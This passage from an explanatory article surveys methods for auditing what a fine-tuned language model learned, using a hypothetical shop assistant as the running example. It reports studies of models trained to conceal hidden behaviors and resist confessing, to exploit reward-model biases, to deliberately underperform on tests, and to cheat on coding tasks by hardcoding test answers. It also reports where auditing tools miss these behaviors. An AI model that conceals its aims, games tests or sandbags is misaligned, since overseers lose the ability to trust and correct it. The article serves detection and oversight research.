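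A model may also fail to mention a policy that has no special trigger. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) reports that models trained on transcripts of an unusual behavior rarely describe it when asked, whereas models trained on documents about the behavior readily do. The questions used to get the results on risk and insecure code named the possible answers, which may explain why those results seem to conflict with this one. The shop trained its student on transcripts, so the auditor can expect to learn more from specific questions than from "Do you have any special rules?"

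Some developers also train models not to disclose a behavior. Prasanna and colleagues found that students distilled from such models admitted the behavior more often than their teachers did.

### Explanations of particular answers

The auditor can ask the student why it gave a particular answer instead of asking it for a rule. Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested such explanations by showing models worked examples of multiple-choice questions in which the right answer always came first. The models began to favor the first option, but their explanations gave other reasons. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes later experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in the prompt. The models used the hints but mentioned them in their written reasoning only a minority of the time.

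An explanation that leaves out a cause can still contain useful information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) had one set of models predict another model's answers, with and without that model's explanations of earlier answers. The explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Despite the title, the experiment mainly tests whether an explanation fits the behavior. For example, "I recommend well-made products" would help someone predict what the shop's student recommends if well-made products were also the ones in the right price range.

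A more direct test of what caused an answer is to ask the model for a change to the input that would reverse it. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models edited inputs to change their own answers, and the researchers ran the edited inputs to check whether the answers changed. The share of edits that worked rose 12 points with each doubling of model size. This trend may not continue, since *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found no clear relation with size among companies' proprietary models.

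The shop's auditor could ask the student what price would have made it recommend the other heater, then send the same message with that price. They should repeat both steps several times because, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out, a model can give different answers and explanations for the same input. The paper argues that this is one reason existing tests of faithfulness don't suit self-explanations.

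### Whether a model can detect changes to its internal activity

Some researchers have tried to establish privileged access by changing a model's internal activity and asking whether it can detect the change. The text contains no sign of the change, so a correct answer has to depend on the model's internal state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey added vectors representing concepts to the internal activity of Claude models. The models sometimes reported an injected thought and occasionally named the concept. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never reported one.

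Lindsey counts a model's true statement about itself as introspection only if the statement depends on the internal state it describes and the model didn't infer that state from its own earlier output. It wouldn't be introspection, for example, if a model correctly called itself a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) because developers had trained it to say so.

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar and colleagues found the same partial ability in open models. In one setting, Gemma reported 10.8% of injections, with no false alarms. When the researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with refusing requests, it reported 63.8%, with false alarms in 7.3% of trials without an injection. The researchers suggest that chatbot training teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states. If so, a student's statement that it has no hidden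 preferences may partly result from that training.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that models could detect an injection without reliably identifying what had been injected, and tended to guess common, concrete things such as an apple. This is confabulation, a fluent and sincere-sounding report that is false. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) traced part of a related split to separate components. One group influenced whether a model reported a change, while another helped it select where in the text the change had occurred.

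Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that even successful detection proves less than it seems to. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 70B and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B often reported injected thoughts in these trials. When the researchers offered a separate answer for manipulation through the prompt, neither model could reliably distinguish it from injection. The models may have been responding to anything unusual, without representing their internal states as such.

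Zou and colleagues disagree that this rules out introspection. They count detecting a change in one's own internal activity as introspective access if the report depends on that change and isn't just a direct translation of it into words. For the auditor, this disagreement about definitions matters less than whether the reports are reliable.

The most discouraging evidence on that question comes from *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026). Ferrara altered internal components of eight open models while they answered ordinary benchmark questions, then asked the models whether anything had changed. In some sham trials, nothing had been altered. The study made more than 78,000 measurements. In the main comparison of real and sham trials, the models' reports had an AUC of 0.5007, no better than guessing.

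Ferrara trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, which could still detect the changes in two of the models, with 95.8% accuracy in one and 75% in the other. A model that Ferrara trained to report such changes correctly identified all 100 real changes and all 100 shams. One version of Qwen gave the same yes-or-no answer in every trial, but its stated confidence fell when something had changed, with an AUC of 0.647. The auditor might therefore learn more by also asking the student how sure it is.

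Ferrara's models were smaller than those that performed best in other studies, and they were changed in different ways. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such details can matter. The researchers altered a model's processing of one sentence out of nine and asked it which one. The model was right 89.6% of the time when they made the change at the first layer, but only 37.7% when they made it at the seventh. Finding the sentence may also require little self-knowledge, since a probe found it more often than chance even in networks with random weights.

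A November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favorable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable. That seems fair, but even a model that detected every injection might be unable to state its rules. An injected vector is active while the model answers and is unusual compared with the model's normal activity. A learned rule, however, is normal for the student. Rule 4 is stored in its weights, and nothing about lawyers needs to be active while the auditor asks about rules in general.

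The fixed vector that Wang and colleagues found is a partial exception, because it is active during every question, including questions about the model itself. This may be why models can report a general tendency to take risks more easily than a trigger. It can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues also found that a fixed vector was enough to make a model follow the policy that had a trigger, and that model still reported its policy poorly.

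### The shop assistant's five rules

None of these experiments used a student model distilled from a written rulebook, so the closest results can only suggest how the shop's student would do.

If the auditor asks the student whether it names competitors, the student will probably say no. The auditor can check whether that answer fits the student's behavior with a few customer questions about where a kettle is cheaper. A customer question about couriers can help to show which version of the rule causes the behavior. Even a correct answer is weak evidence that the student has privileged access to facts about itself, because the starting model would probably guess that shop assistants avoid naming rivals.

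Rule 2 is closest to the weights that Plunkett and colleagues studied. The student might well report that it favors the shop's own brand and that price matters, but the auditor shouldn't expect it to state the 10% limit accurately. It may also give a more flattering explanation, such as that it always looks for the best deal for the customer. The auditor can test that explanation by swapping the brand names while keeping the prices and descriptions the same. If the recommendation follows the shop's name, the explanation is wrong. Even an exact report of the 10% limit wouldn't demonstrate privileged access, because an outsider could find the limit by varying the prices.

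A model's report of its refund rules can match the shop's rulebook and still misdescribe what the model does. If the student model copied a teacher that quoted the £50 limit but often approved £60 refunds, it would report that limit but exceed it in practice. If the student also says it always checks the receipt first, the auditor can send the same request with and without a receipt. If the decision never changes, the receipt doesn't affect it.

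Because of the reversal curse, the wording of the question matters for rule 4. To answer "When do you pass a customer to a human?", the student has to get from the behavior to the trigger, and it may not mention lawyers even if it follows the rule perfectly. "What do you do if a customer mentions a lawyer?" supplies the trigger, but a student that never saw such a conversation could guess a sensible answer just as well. Only sending real messages about lawyers to both the student and the starting model can show whether the answer fits what the student learned.

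Brevity is a broad trait, like a taste for risk, so it should be among the easiest to report. The auditor can ask both models to rate the length of their replies from 0 to 100. Only a difference between the two ratings would be evidence of rule 5. The exception for safety is harder to report, because "I keep my answers short" would be accurate for nearly every conversation but not for one with a customer who wants a heater for a child's bedroom.

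If the auditor asks whether safety or own-brand products come first, almost any assistant would answer safety. As with the value rankings that Chiu and colleagues collected, the student's stated order may not match its choices. The heater it chooses is therefore better evidence of its priorities.

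## Training a model to report what it learned

Plunkett and colleagues made models' self-reports more accurate by training the models on correct reports. The shop's auditor can't do this with the student, because writing correct reports would require already knowing its rules. But the auditor can make other students whose rules are known, train them to report those rules, and hope the skill carries over to the shop's student.

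### Learning from students with known behaviors

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on small models in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*. They made 4,760 copies of a model and gave each a different hidden topic. One copy, for example, brought basketball into its answers only when the user's message began with a specific three-digit code. They then trained a single adapter on 4,660 of the copies so that any copy with the adapter attached would correctly answer "What topic were you trained on?"

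They tested the adapter on the other 100 copies, and a judge scored the answers on a five-point scale. For a model with 4 billion weights, the average score was 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 1.38 when it guessed the topic from each copy's replies to 20 ordinary questions, but it did about as well as the adapter when the questions included the secret code.

Another of their experiments is closer to the problem of a deleted rulebook. They had GPT-4o-mini write a news headline and spread its content over 100 stories without stating it in any one sentence, then trained a copy of the model on the stories. After training on 8,760 such copies, an adapter trained to state the headline scored 4.22 on new copies. An adapter can therefore learn to summarize something that a model's training texts never state outright. The auditor needs this ability to recover the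 rulebook from a student trained only on the teacher's replies.

The adapters didn't transfer between tasks. The one trained on hidden topics scored 1.25 on headlines, and the one trained on headlines scored 1.22 on topics. Goel and colleagues also trained an adapter to report the secret code instead of the topic, and it got none of the 100 codes right on any of the five models. They compare the problem to a program that prints "yes" only for one password, which it stores in scrambled form. Anyone who reads the program can see that it might print "yes", but finding the password is much harder. They call this explanation partly speculative, but it fits the earlier finding that models that can describe their behavior often can't identify its trigger. Such an adapter might reveal that the shop's student sometimes passes customers to a human, without revealing that lawyers are the trigger.

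### How introspection adapters work

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, extended the method to larger models and a much wider range of behaviors. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Describe a behavior, such as downplaying fire risks, in a model's system prompt. Collect its answers and discard those that don't show the behavior.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the starting model on the remaining answers, without the system prompt. Repeat this for hundreds of behaviors.
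3. For each copy, write questions about its behavior and correct answers in the first person, such as "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead".
4. Train one adapter, shared by all the copies, to make each copy give its own correct answers.
5. Collect reports from copies left out of step 4, and train the adapter to prefer accurate reports to invented ones.
6. Attach the adapter to an unfamiliar student built on the same starting model, and ask about its behavior.

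The first two steps are the same ones the shop used to make its student, except that each copy learns one behavior instead of five rules. Shenoy and colleagues made 682 copies with behaviors in eight categories, including harmful and harmless characters, odd habits, habits with triggers, and simple decision rules such as always choosing the cheapest home. Most experiments started with Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights.

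The loss in step 4 is

L(A) = − average over i, x and y of log p(y | x; M ⊕ Δᵢ ⊕ A)

where M is the starting model, Δᵢ is the set of added weights that gives copy i its behavior, and A is the shared adapter. The symbol ⊕ means that the added weights are in use. The question is x, and y is the correct description of the copy's behavior. Training changes only A, so the loss falls when A makes each copy more likely to describe itself correctly.

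Adapter A is the same for every copy, so it can't describe each copy's behavior correctly without using Δᵢ. But it can lower the loss considerably by identifying only the category of the behavior and guessing within it. Suppose there are 600 copies in six equal categories, and each behavior has one fixed description. An adapter that ignores Δᵢ can at best give each description a probability of 1/600, for a loss of ln 600, or about 6.4. If it learns to recognize only the category, the loss falls to ln 100, or about 4.6. Its reports would then sound specific and belong to the right category, but 99 out of 100 would be wrong.

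Step 5 penalizes such reports directly. Shenoy and colleagues left 10% of the copies out of the earlier training, sampled reports from those copies and had a judge score each report from 1 to 10. They formed pairs in which the better report scored at least 7 and the worse one at least 2 points less. Some pairs combined the true description with a description of an unrelated behavior. They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the better report relative to the worse one. This improved accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar types of behavior.

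### Results on unfamiliar students

AuditBench is a set of 56 models that researchers gave hidden behaviors and then trained not to confess. An AI agent investigates each model and makes ten guesses, succeeding if any is right. With an introspection adapter among its tools, the agent succeeded 59% of the time. It succeeded 53% of the time with the next-best tool that Shenoy and colleagues compared, and 44% with the best tool that reads internal activity.

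That six-point lead may not hold up. In a later revision of *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report 58.0% for their best black-box tool, which uses a second model to write many openings for the target model to continue. They didn't test introspection adapters, so the 59% and the 58.0% come from different comparisons, and the one-point difference means little. But their tool's gains were mostly on models trained on documents about their own behavior, and were much smaller on models trained on transcripts, which is how the shop trained its student.

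When the researchers asked the 56 models direct questions with the adapter attached, 50 named their hidden behavior at least once. But Shenoy and colleagues note in their own summary of the work that this kind of measure counts only correct reports and doesn't help the auditor distinguish them from incorrect ones.

Their test on nine models shows how hard that can be. The models refused harmful requests in plain English but complied when the requests were in a cipher. With the adapter attached, between 7% and 28% of each model's answers described the behavior correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 condensed the answers into a list of five candidates, and the list included the right behavior 57.8% of the time. In one successful list, the top candidate was that the model downplays medical emergencies, a false claim the adapter often produced. The right answer, that the model follows requests uncritically,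 came second. None of the models' answers mentioned the cipher.

The judges were also lenient. One judge's instructions count "I have issues with response length" as a correct report from a model that writes overlong answers. That sentence would also be correct for the shop's student, which learned to be brief. Another judge's instructions don't require exact quantities, so "I favor the shop's own brand" would probably count as a full recovery of rule 2, even though it omits the 10% limit.

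The adapter worked better on larger models. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, the share of correct reports about new behaviors of familiar types rose from 37.7% for the model with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% for the one with 14 billion. Without the adapter, the share stayed below 10% at every size.

A wider range of training behaviors also helped, but less on unfamiliar types. With the 14-billion-weight model, going from one category to seven raised the share of correct reports from 20.5% to 64.4% on new behaviors from the training categories. On AuditBench, the share rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, then stopped improving. The number of behaviors within a category mattered much less. An adapter for the 70-billion-weight Llama did as well on AuditBench with 40% of the behaviors as with all of them. An auditor with a limited budget should therefore make students that cover more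 categories, rather than more students per category.

### Sixteen behaviors out of 52

The closest test to a whole rulebook used a model with 52 related behaviors. Its developers had trained it to exploit the biases of a reward model and to conceal that aim, so all 52 were ways to get a high score. When Shenoy and colleagues asked it 100 general questions, it reported 2 of the behaviors without the adapter and 16 with it, but it never reported that it was trying to get a high score.

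The answers covered 16 of the 52 behaviors on the true list, or 31%. The researchers counted the real behaviors in the answers but not the invented ones, so the hallucination rate is unknown.

For someone recovering a rulebook, the missing purpose may matter more than the 36 missing behaviors. Of the 16 behaviors the model admitted, its developers had directly trained only 15, and it had generalized to the other one. An auditor could have predicted that one from the purpose, but perhaps not from a list of the other 15. Suppose the shop's staff had written "protect our profits" above their five rules. The student might have learned to talk customers out of returning things, which none of the rules mentions. An auditor who recovered only the five rules would not expect this.

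The adapter may have missed the purpose because each of its training answers described one behavior, and none gave a reason that explained several behaviors. The developers had also trained this model to conceal its aim, which may have made the aim harder for the adapter to report. Another possibility is that the model learned 52 separate habits without any shared aim. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

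The training answers also left out the priorities among rules, so reports like these wouldn't show which heater the student recommends for a child's bedroom. The auditor could try to fix this by training the adapter on students distilled from complete rulebooks, with answers that state which rule takes priority.

### A reporter made for one student

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, take a different approach. Their method, SAR (Stabilized Adapter for self-Report), trains a new adapter for each student. It doesn't need hundreds of other students, but it does need the student's weights and the data used to fine-tune it. The adapter minimizes

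L = L_CE + λ_A L_A + λ_S L_S

where λ_A and λ_S set the importance of the second and third terms (1 and 10 in the main experiments). The three terms work as follows:

- L_CE is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. The training text consists of 37 general questions with the beginnings of answers, such as "Yes. Under some prompt conditions, I can start". This term keeps the model from refusing to answer or drifting into another language.
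- L_A keeps the learned behavior active inside the model while it describes itself. The researchers average the student's internal activity over up to 500 prompts from its training data and subtract the average over the same number of ordinary prompts. The result is a direction, v, that should represent the behavior. At each of several layers, the penalty is max(0, η − cos(h, v)), where h is the current activity and the cosine measures how closely it points along v. With η = 0.2, a cosine of 0.05 costs 0.15, and a cosine of 0.2 or more costs nothing.
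- L_S stops the model from performing the behavior when it should be describing it. It has the form max(0, τ − cos(h, s)), where s is a direction that separates describing a trait in plain English from acting it out, and τ is a threshold for each layer.

In one test, the student replied in French whenever a hidden marker appeared in the message. At a fixed point in training, the full method produced at least one clear and correct report on 53% of questions. The rate fell to 16% without L_A and 19% without L_S. Without L_CE, 498 of 500 answers were in French.

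Kutsyk and Zieliński compared SAR with a published introspection adapter on eight versions of a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. Seven had a hidden behavior and one had none. They asked each version 100 questions, five times each, and counted a question as a hit if at least one of the five answers described the behavior. This measure is generous. If each answer independently has a 20% chance of being right, about 67% of questions will be hits (1 − 0.8⁵).

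The introspection adapter's hit rate ranged from zero, for the student that switched to French entirely, to 100%, for a student that inserted French phrases into English answers. Averaged over all eight versions, the hit rate was 39% for the introspection adapter and 66% for SAR. SAR's lowest rate was 13%.

Four people and two AI models then rechecked a sample of the automatic judge's decisions. The table shows the estimated percentage of individual answers that described the true behavior, after correcting for the judge's errors. Each estimate is based on only about seven rechecked answers for each of the judge's two verdicts.

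| Hidden behavior | Introspection adapter | SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to French | 4 | 57 |
| Inserts French phrases | 100 | 30 |
| Formats answers as a computer terminal session | 75 | 17 |
| Phrases everything as a request for cooperation | 0 | 9 |
| Gives false answers | 16 | 73 |
| Gives dangerous advice | 10 | 77 |
| Brings up German nationalism and imperial or Nazi history | 15 | 40 |

The recheck weakens the claim that SAR works on every behavior. For requests for cooperation, raters cast 29 votes on answers the judge had counted as correct, and only 3 of those votes agreed with the judge.

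For the students that switched to French or asked for cooperation, at least 99% of the introspection adapter's answers confidently described a behavior the student didn't have. Over all eight versions, 59% of its answers were invented, compared with 29% for SAR. The recheck raised SAR's figure to 35% and left the adapter's unchanged.

The auditor can't easily tell which kind of result to expect, because it can depend on the shop's fine-tuning settings, which the auditor may not know. When Kutsyk and Zieliński used different settings to teach models to insert French phrases, the introspection adapter's hit rate fell from 100% to 10%, while SAR's stayed between 61% and 81%.

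SAR needs the transcripts, which the shop may have deleted along with the rulebook. If the shop kept them, the auditor can just read them, so SAR is useful mainly for finding out what the student learned beyond them, or failed to learn. Rule 4 would still be hard to find, because a random sample of 500 conversations has only about a 22% chance of including one that mentions a lawyer, and one conversation would barely change the average. The direction v would probably represent shopping in general more than any of the five rules.

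The published hit rates also benefit from information an auditor wouldn't have. The researchers saved each SAR adapter at several points in training and generally reported the version whose answers best matched the known behavior. The chosen versions still scored well on different questions, but scoring any version requires knowing the behavior. For the student that switched to French, the chosen version gave a clear and correct report on 89% of questions. In a separate run, the version saved at a fixed point in training did so on 53%, which is probably a better guide to what an auditor would get.

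### Reading the student or guessing

A correct report could come from information in the student's weights or from a lucky guess based on familiar types of behavior. There is good evidence that introspection adapters use the weights, since a single adapter gives different correct answers when attached to different students. Shenoy and colleagues found that even a very small adapter, one fixed vector added at one layer of a model, more than doubled the rate of correct reports. That vector is the same for every student, so it can't contain their individual descriptions.

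They also examined the layers of a student that had learned to add safety warnings about protective gear. Even without an adapter, words related to this habit were among the likely next words at the middle layers, but they became less likely before the output. With an adapter, they remained likely through the last layer. The adapter seems to amplify information already in the student.

But some of the adapter's reports are guesses based on its training. When the researchers attached it to the starting model, which had none of the implanted behaviors, many of its reports still described behaviors from the training set. In another test, they added harmless characters to the training categories, and the average share of correct reports on AuditBench's more harmful behaviors fell from 40.5% to 25.6%, even though the students being tested were the same. Shenoy and colleagues think so many harmless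 examples made the adapter less likely to report harm.

An adapter may detect roughly what kind of behavior a model has but fill in the details from the adapter's own training. The UK AI Security Institute made two models that deliberately underperform on tests. With an adapter attached, 33.0% of their answers claimed some kind of deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8% for models that didn't underperform. But the details were mostly wrong. A typical answer was that the model would get questions about current events wrong unless the user gave a password, which is how the adapter's training examples worked.

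By those figures, one such claim roughly doubles the odds that the model is deliberately underperforming (33.0 ÷ 15.8 ≈ 2.1). An auditor who started with odds of 1 to 20 would only get to about 1 to 10. Further answers from the same model add less than this, because the adapter tends to repeat its mistakes. Shenoy and colleagues had no suitable harmless model to use as a control, and they warn that the two models may share some irrelevant feature with the adapter's training examples.

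Goel and colleagues argue that any information about a change in a model's weights must be privileged. A stricter standard would require the model to know more than an outsider with the same behavioral evidence, and an outsider who had the secret code could identify the topics about as well as the model. Shenoy and colleagues don't claim that their adapters produce introspection in this stricter sense, but the auditor only needs the reports to be accurate.

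Shenoy and colleagues trained the adapter to report the intended behavior even for some copies that never showed it in testing. Leaving out such copies made no clear difference to the results. Even so, an adapter trained this way could learn to report what a student's training data demonstrated, whether or not the student does it. In the shop example, the adapter might report a preference for the shop's own brand that the student never acquired.

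Several controls help distinguish reports of what the model learned from guesses. The simplest is to attach the adapter to the starting model and disregard any report that is equally common there. A stricter control is to attach it to copies of the starting model fine-tuned on ordinary customer chats written without a rulebook. If those copies also report favoring the store's own brand, the adapter is probably responding to the subject of shopping.

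Other controls apply when the reporter is being trained. Shenoy and colleagues removed explicit statements of the decision rules from the practice students' training answers, so that the students would learn to follow a rule without stating it. They also included false triggers, which didn't set off the behavior, so that a student would learn its actual trigger instead of responding to anything odd in a message.

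Kutsyk and Zieliński ran two more checks on the student that switched to French. They replaced the direction v with a random one that had the same geometry across layers, and the adapter produced no correct reports in 500 answers. They also made SAR adapters for the student at five stages of its training. The hit rate was at most 8% at the two stages when the student had barely learned to switch, and above 50% once it had mostly learned to. The training data was the same throughout, so the reports weren't simply a summary of it. These results are good evidence that SAR's reports reflect what the student learned, but they come from a single behavior with an obvious sign.

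Their control without a hidden behavior gave less clear results. That student had learned to give thorough answers, and it already said so on 55% of questions without any adapter. SAR raised this to 72%. With the introspection adapter it fell to 36%, and the student mostly invented quirks instead. The answer openings that SAR trains on also presuppose something unusual, since even those that start with "No" continue with phrases such as "the thing to watch is that I can". An auditor should therefore expect a student without quirks to invent some.

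The shop's auditor could combine these ideas by writing several hundred rulebooks for imaginary shops, with refund limits from £10 to £200 and different preferences for own-brand products, and distilling a student from each. If the auditor has the shop's student but not its starting model, they could distill the practice rulebooks into copies of the student. Shenoy and colleagues tried something similar, and only 8% to 10% of the adapter's answers identified the original hidden behavior, compared with 22% to 26% when the behavior was added after the adapter was trained.

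The auditor could also train the adapter to answer yes-or-no questions about particular rules. In one experiment, Shenoy and colleagues got over 90% accuracy on questions about whether a model had a given behavior. Telling a £50 limit from a £60 one is probably much harder, but the auditor can measure how well the adapter does this by testing it on imaginary shops kept out of training. If the adapter reports a limit of about £50 for those shops whether the true figure is £20 or £150, its report of £50 for the real shop is not evidence that the real limit is £50.

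## Investigations that combine questioning, testing and internal evidence

The auditor can combine methods by asking the student about its rules, sending it customer messages to check its answers, and searching its internal activity for subjects they hadn't thought to ask about. But nobody knows what there is to find in a real model, so when a search finds nothing, the method may have failed or the model may have nothing hidden. Researchers therefore test their methods in auditing games, where one group gives a model a hidden behavior and another group tries to identify it without being told what it is.

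### From human teams to investigator agents

Marks and colleagues (2025) introduced these games in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. Their model had an aim of reward hacking, which they had trained it to conceal. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four human teams that investigated the model found the aim.

The work also introduced user persona sampling, in which the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues explain in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) that training a model to keep a secret may mainly affect how it behaves as the assistant, so it may reveal the secret when it writes as somebody else. Auditors who see only outputs can still fail. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a later game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed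 on tests.

Bricken and colleagues (2025) replaced human teams with investigator agents, language models that question a target model, use whatever tools they have and report what they think the target is hiding. A human team can't replay a game once it knows the answer, but an agent remembers nothing from its last attempt, so researchers can run the same game many times and compare tools.

### Fifty-six models with one hidden behavior each

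AuditBench covers 14 behaviors. Some, such as flattery, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in specific situations. For example, a model may subtly favor Russia's interests in policy discussions, or give only positive feedback to users who are Anthropic researchers. Sheshadri and colleagues used two methods to teach Llama 3.3 each behavior and two methods to train each resulting model not to confess, which produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

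One way of teaching the behavior was transcript distillation. The researchers put the behavior in the system prompt of a Claude model and collected 3,000 conversations, including borderline ones in which the behavior should not appear. They added 3,000 ordinary conversations and fine-tuned Llama on all 6,000, computing the loss only on the assistant's messages. This is close to what the shop did, except that the teacher and student here were different models. The other way was synthetic document fine-tuning, which used 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which researchers had observed the behavior.

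To teach its models not to confess, AuditBench used an automated attacker to extract confessions from a Claude model that had the behavior in its prompt. Half of the AuditBench models learned to imitate those replies with the confessions edited out. The other half were trained with KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization), using the edited replies as good examples and the original confessions as bad ones. KTO was better at preventing confessions.

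The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target, set the target's system prompt and, in most conditions, use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses, which a classifier compared with the true behavior. Each figure in this table comes from 896 investigations, with 16 runs per model.

| Additional tool | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None, only ordinary chat | 35.5 |
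| A helper model writes many texts for the target to continue, with no chat format | 58.0 |
| A helper model writes many contexts in which the target writes the user's message | 53.2 |
| A helper model writes many messages with the first words of the target's reply | 51.6 |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0 |
| Summaries of conversations by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9 |
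| Replies steered toward honesty by a change to internal activity | 22.3 |

The best three conditions depended on the helper, since the same techniques were useless to an agent that had to write its own inputs. Generating 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time also covers subjects the agent might not have considered.

The target's training method affected the agent's success at least as much as the choice of tool did. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents and edited replies, but only 22.2% of the time on models trained on transcripts and KTO. The best tool succeeded 86.6% and 82.6% of the time on the two groups of document-trained models. Since the four groups are equal in size, its overall rate of 58.0% implies an average of about 31% on the transcript-trained models. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage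 points, and nine of the twelve did worse than chat.

### Students that learned from transcripts

A model trained on documents may write out a description of its own behavior when an auditor asks it to continue a plain text. A model trained on transcripts has learned only from examples of the behavior and, as Prasanna and colleagues reported, rarely describes it. The shop's student also learned from transcripts, so the auditor is less likely to get a description from it this way.

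The shop's student model should be easier to audit than an AuditBench model in one respect, because nobody trained it to hide anything. But its training data contains fewer examples of its rules. Half of the conversations used to train an AuditBench model were about one behavior, while hardly any of the shop's conversations mentioned a lawyer.

Ordinary chat rarely uncovered the target model's special treatment of Anthropic researchers, and none of the tools that read internal activity helped. Results were better when a helper set up conversations and the target wrote the user's messages. The target invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the model treated people from different AI companies and identified the behavior in 14 of 16 runs on a transcript-trained model.

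That model was trained on transcripts with no loss on the users' messages, yet it could still generate user messages like those it had seen. The shop's student might do the same. But users from Anthropic were probably common in that model's training data, while lawyers were rare in the shop's. Nobody has measured how common a trigger must be in the training data before a model starts generating user messages that mention it.

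### Clues that the agent fails to use

Many tools revealed evidence of the hidden behavior without helping the agent identify it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap.

In one case, the target had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected and presenting it as a complete solution. The agent had a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the target's internal activity into features with readable labels. While the target answered general questions, the tool listed a feature labeled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications".

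That is a good clue, but agents still had to suspect that the behavior concerned tests, write a problem with no valid solution, supply test cases, and check whether the code solved the problem or only stored the answers. Instead, they asked ordinary questions about puzzles and code, which were on the right subject but never created the situation in which the target would cheat.

The shop's auditor could make the same mistake. If a tool listed a feature for legal disputes, the auditor might ask the student to explain consumer law, but only a complaint that mentions a lawyer would reveal anything about rule 4.

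In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text continuation as a tool, agents never tried it. When they could choose the first words of the target's reply, they often picked words it would probably have written anyway.

Tools can also distract an agent. Agents that read Petri's summaries tested the target only about a third as often as agents with ordinary chat, and in half of the runs with summaries, they used those tests to pursue ideas from the summaries. In 41 of 64 runs with the summaries, agents discovered that one model deferred to mistaken users, up from 17 without them. But they discovered another model's strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60. Steering toward honesty was worse, because the steered models often claimed faults they didn't have, which the agents then investigated.

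An auditor could avoid some of this by investigating through ordinary chat first, writing down the results, and only then looking at the tools' output. Separate runs with and without a tool would do the same. Either approach would produce more guesses, and the auditor would have to test each one.

### Comparing the student with its starting model

The starting model gives the auditor a way to find clues without guessing a subject. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, automated the comparison using outputs alone. They sent 1,000 real chatbot requests to both models and had a language model describe how each pair of replies differed. They grouped similar descriptions, turned each group into a hypothesis and tested it on 500 new requests. A hypothesis has two scores:

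- frequency = requests where the described behavior appears ÷ all requests
- accuracy = requests where the hypothesis names the right model ÷ requests where the behavior appears

One test of this method used a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The hypothesis that the model gave unethical, dangerous or harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%, or 17 of the 500 requests. A rule that rarely applies can therefore still score high on accuracy, which would help an auditor looking for something like rule 4. An auditor who ranked differences only by frequency could miss such a rule.

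The method failed on a Gemma model that had learned to assume its user was a woman. Few of the requests could reveal this assumption, and the model rarely showed it even when they could. The comparison instead found real side effects of the training, which had made the fine-tuned model's replies shorter, less detailed and sometimes incomplete.

The Qwen model's average reply had also shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. So if the shop's student writes shorter replies than its starting model, that is only weak evidence that anyone wrote "be brief". Comparing the student with a copy of the starting model fine-tuned on another shop's chats would be a better test of rule 5.

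Kempf and colleagues also used token probabilities to find the tokens on which two models disagreed most, but mainly found differences in formatting. The shop's auditor would do better to compare the models on realistic customer messages, since general requests rarely involve refunds or rival brands.

An auditor with both sets of weights can compare the models' internal activity, even on text that has nothing to do with the student's training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. For each of the first five token positions j, they calculated

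δ_j = average over samples of (h_j^student − h_j^start)

where h_j is the model's internal activity at a middle layer. They then interpreted δ_j in two ways. They inserted it into a prompt that leads a model to repeat a word, to see which words the difference stood for. They also added a multiple of it to the student's activity while the student answered unrelated requests, which exaggerates whatever the training changed.

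One of their models had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning. The words for its δ included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and exaggerating the difference turned a joke about a barista into one about cat coffee. If the shop's rulebook contained the sentence about its founder, an auditor might find a trace of it this way.

Minder and colleagues gave this evidence to an investigator agent and tested the agent on 33 models. The table shows how often it identified at least the broad subject of the training, and how often it scored 4 or 5 out of 5, which required specific details. One exchange means sending one message to both models.

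| What the agent had | Broad subject (%) | Specific details (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Activity differences and 5 exchanges | 91 | 30 |
| Activity differences and no exchanges | 82 | 24 |
| Sample replies and 50 exchanges | 39 | 1 |

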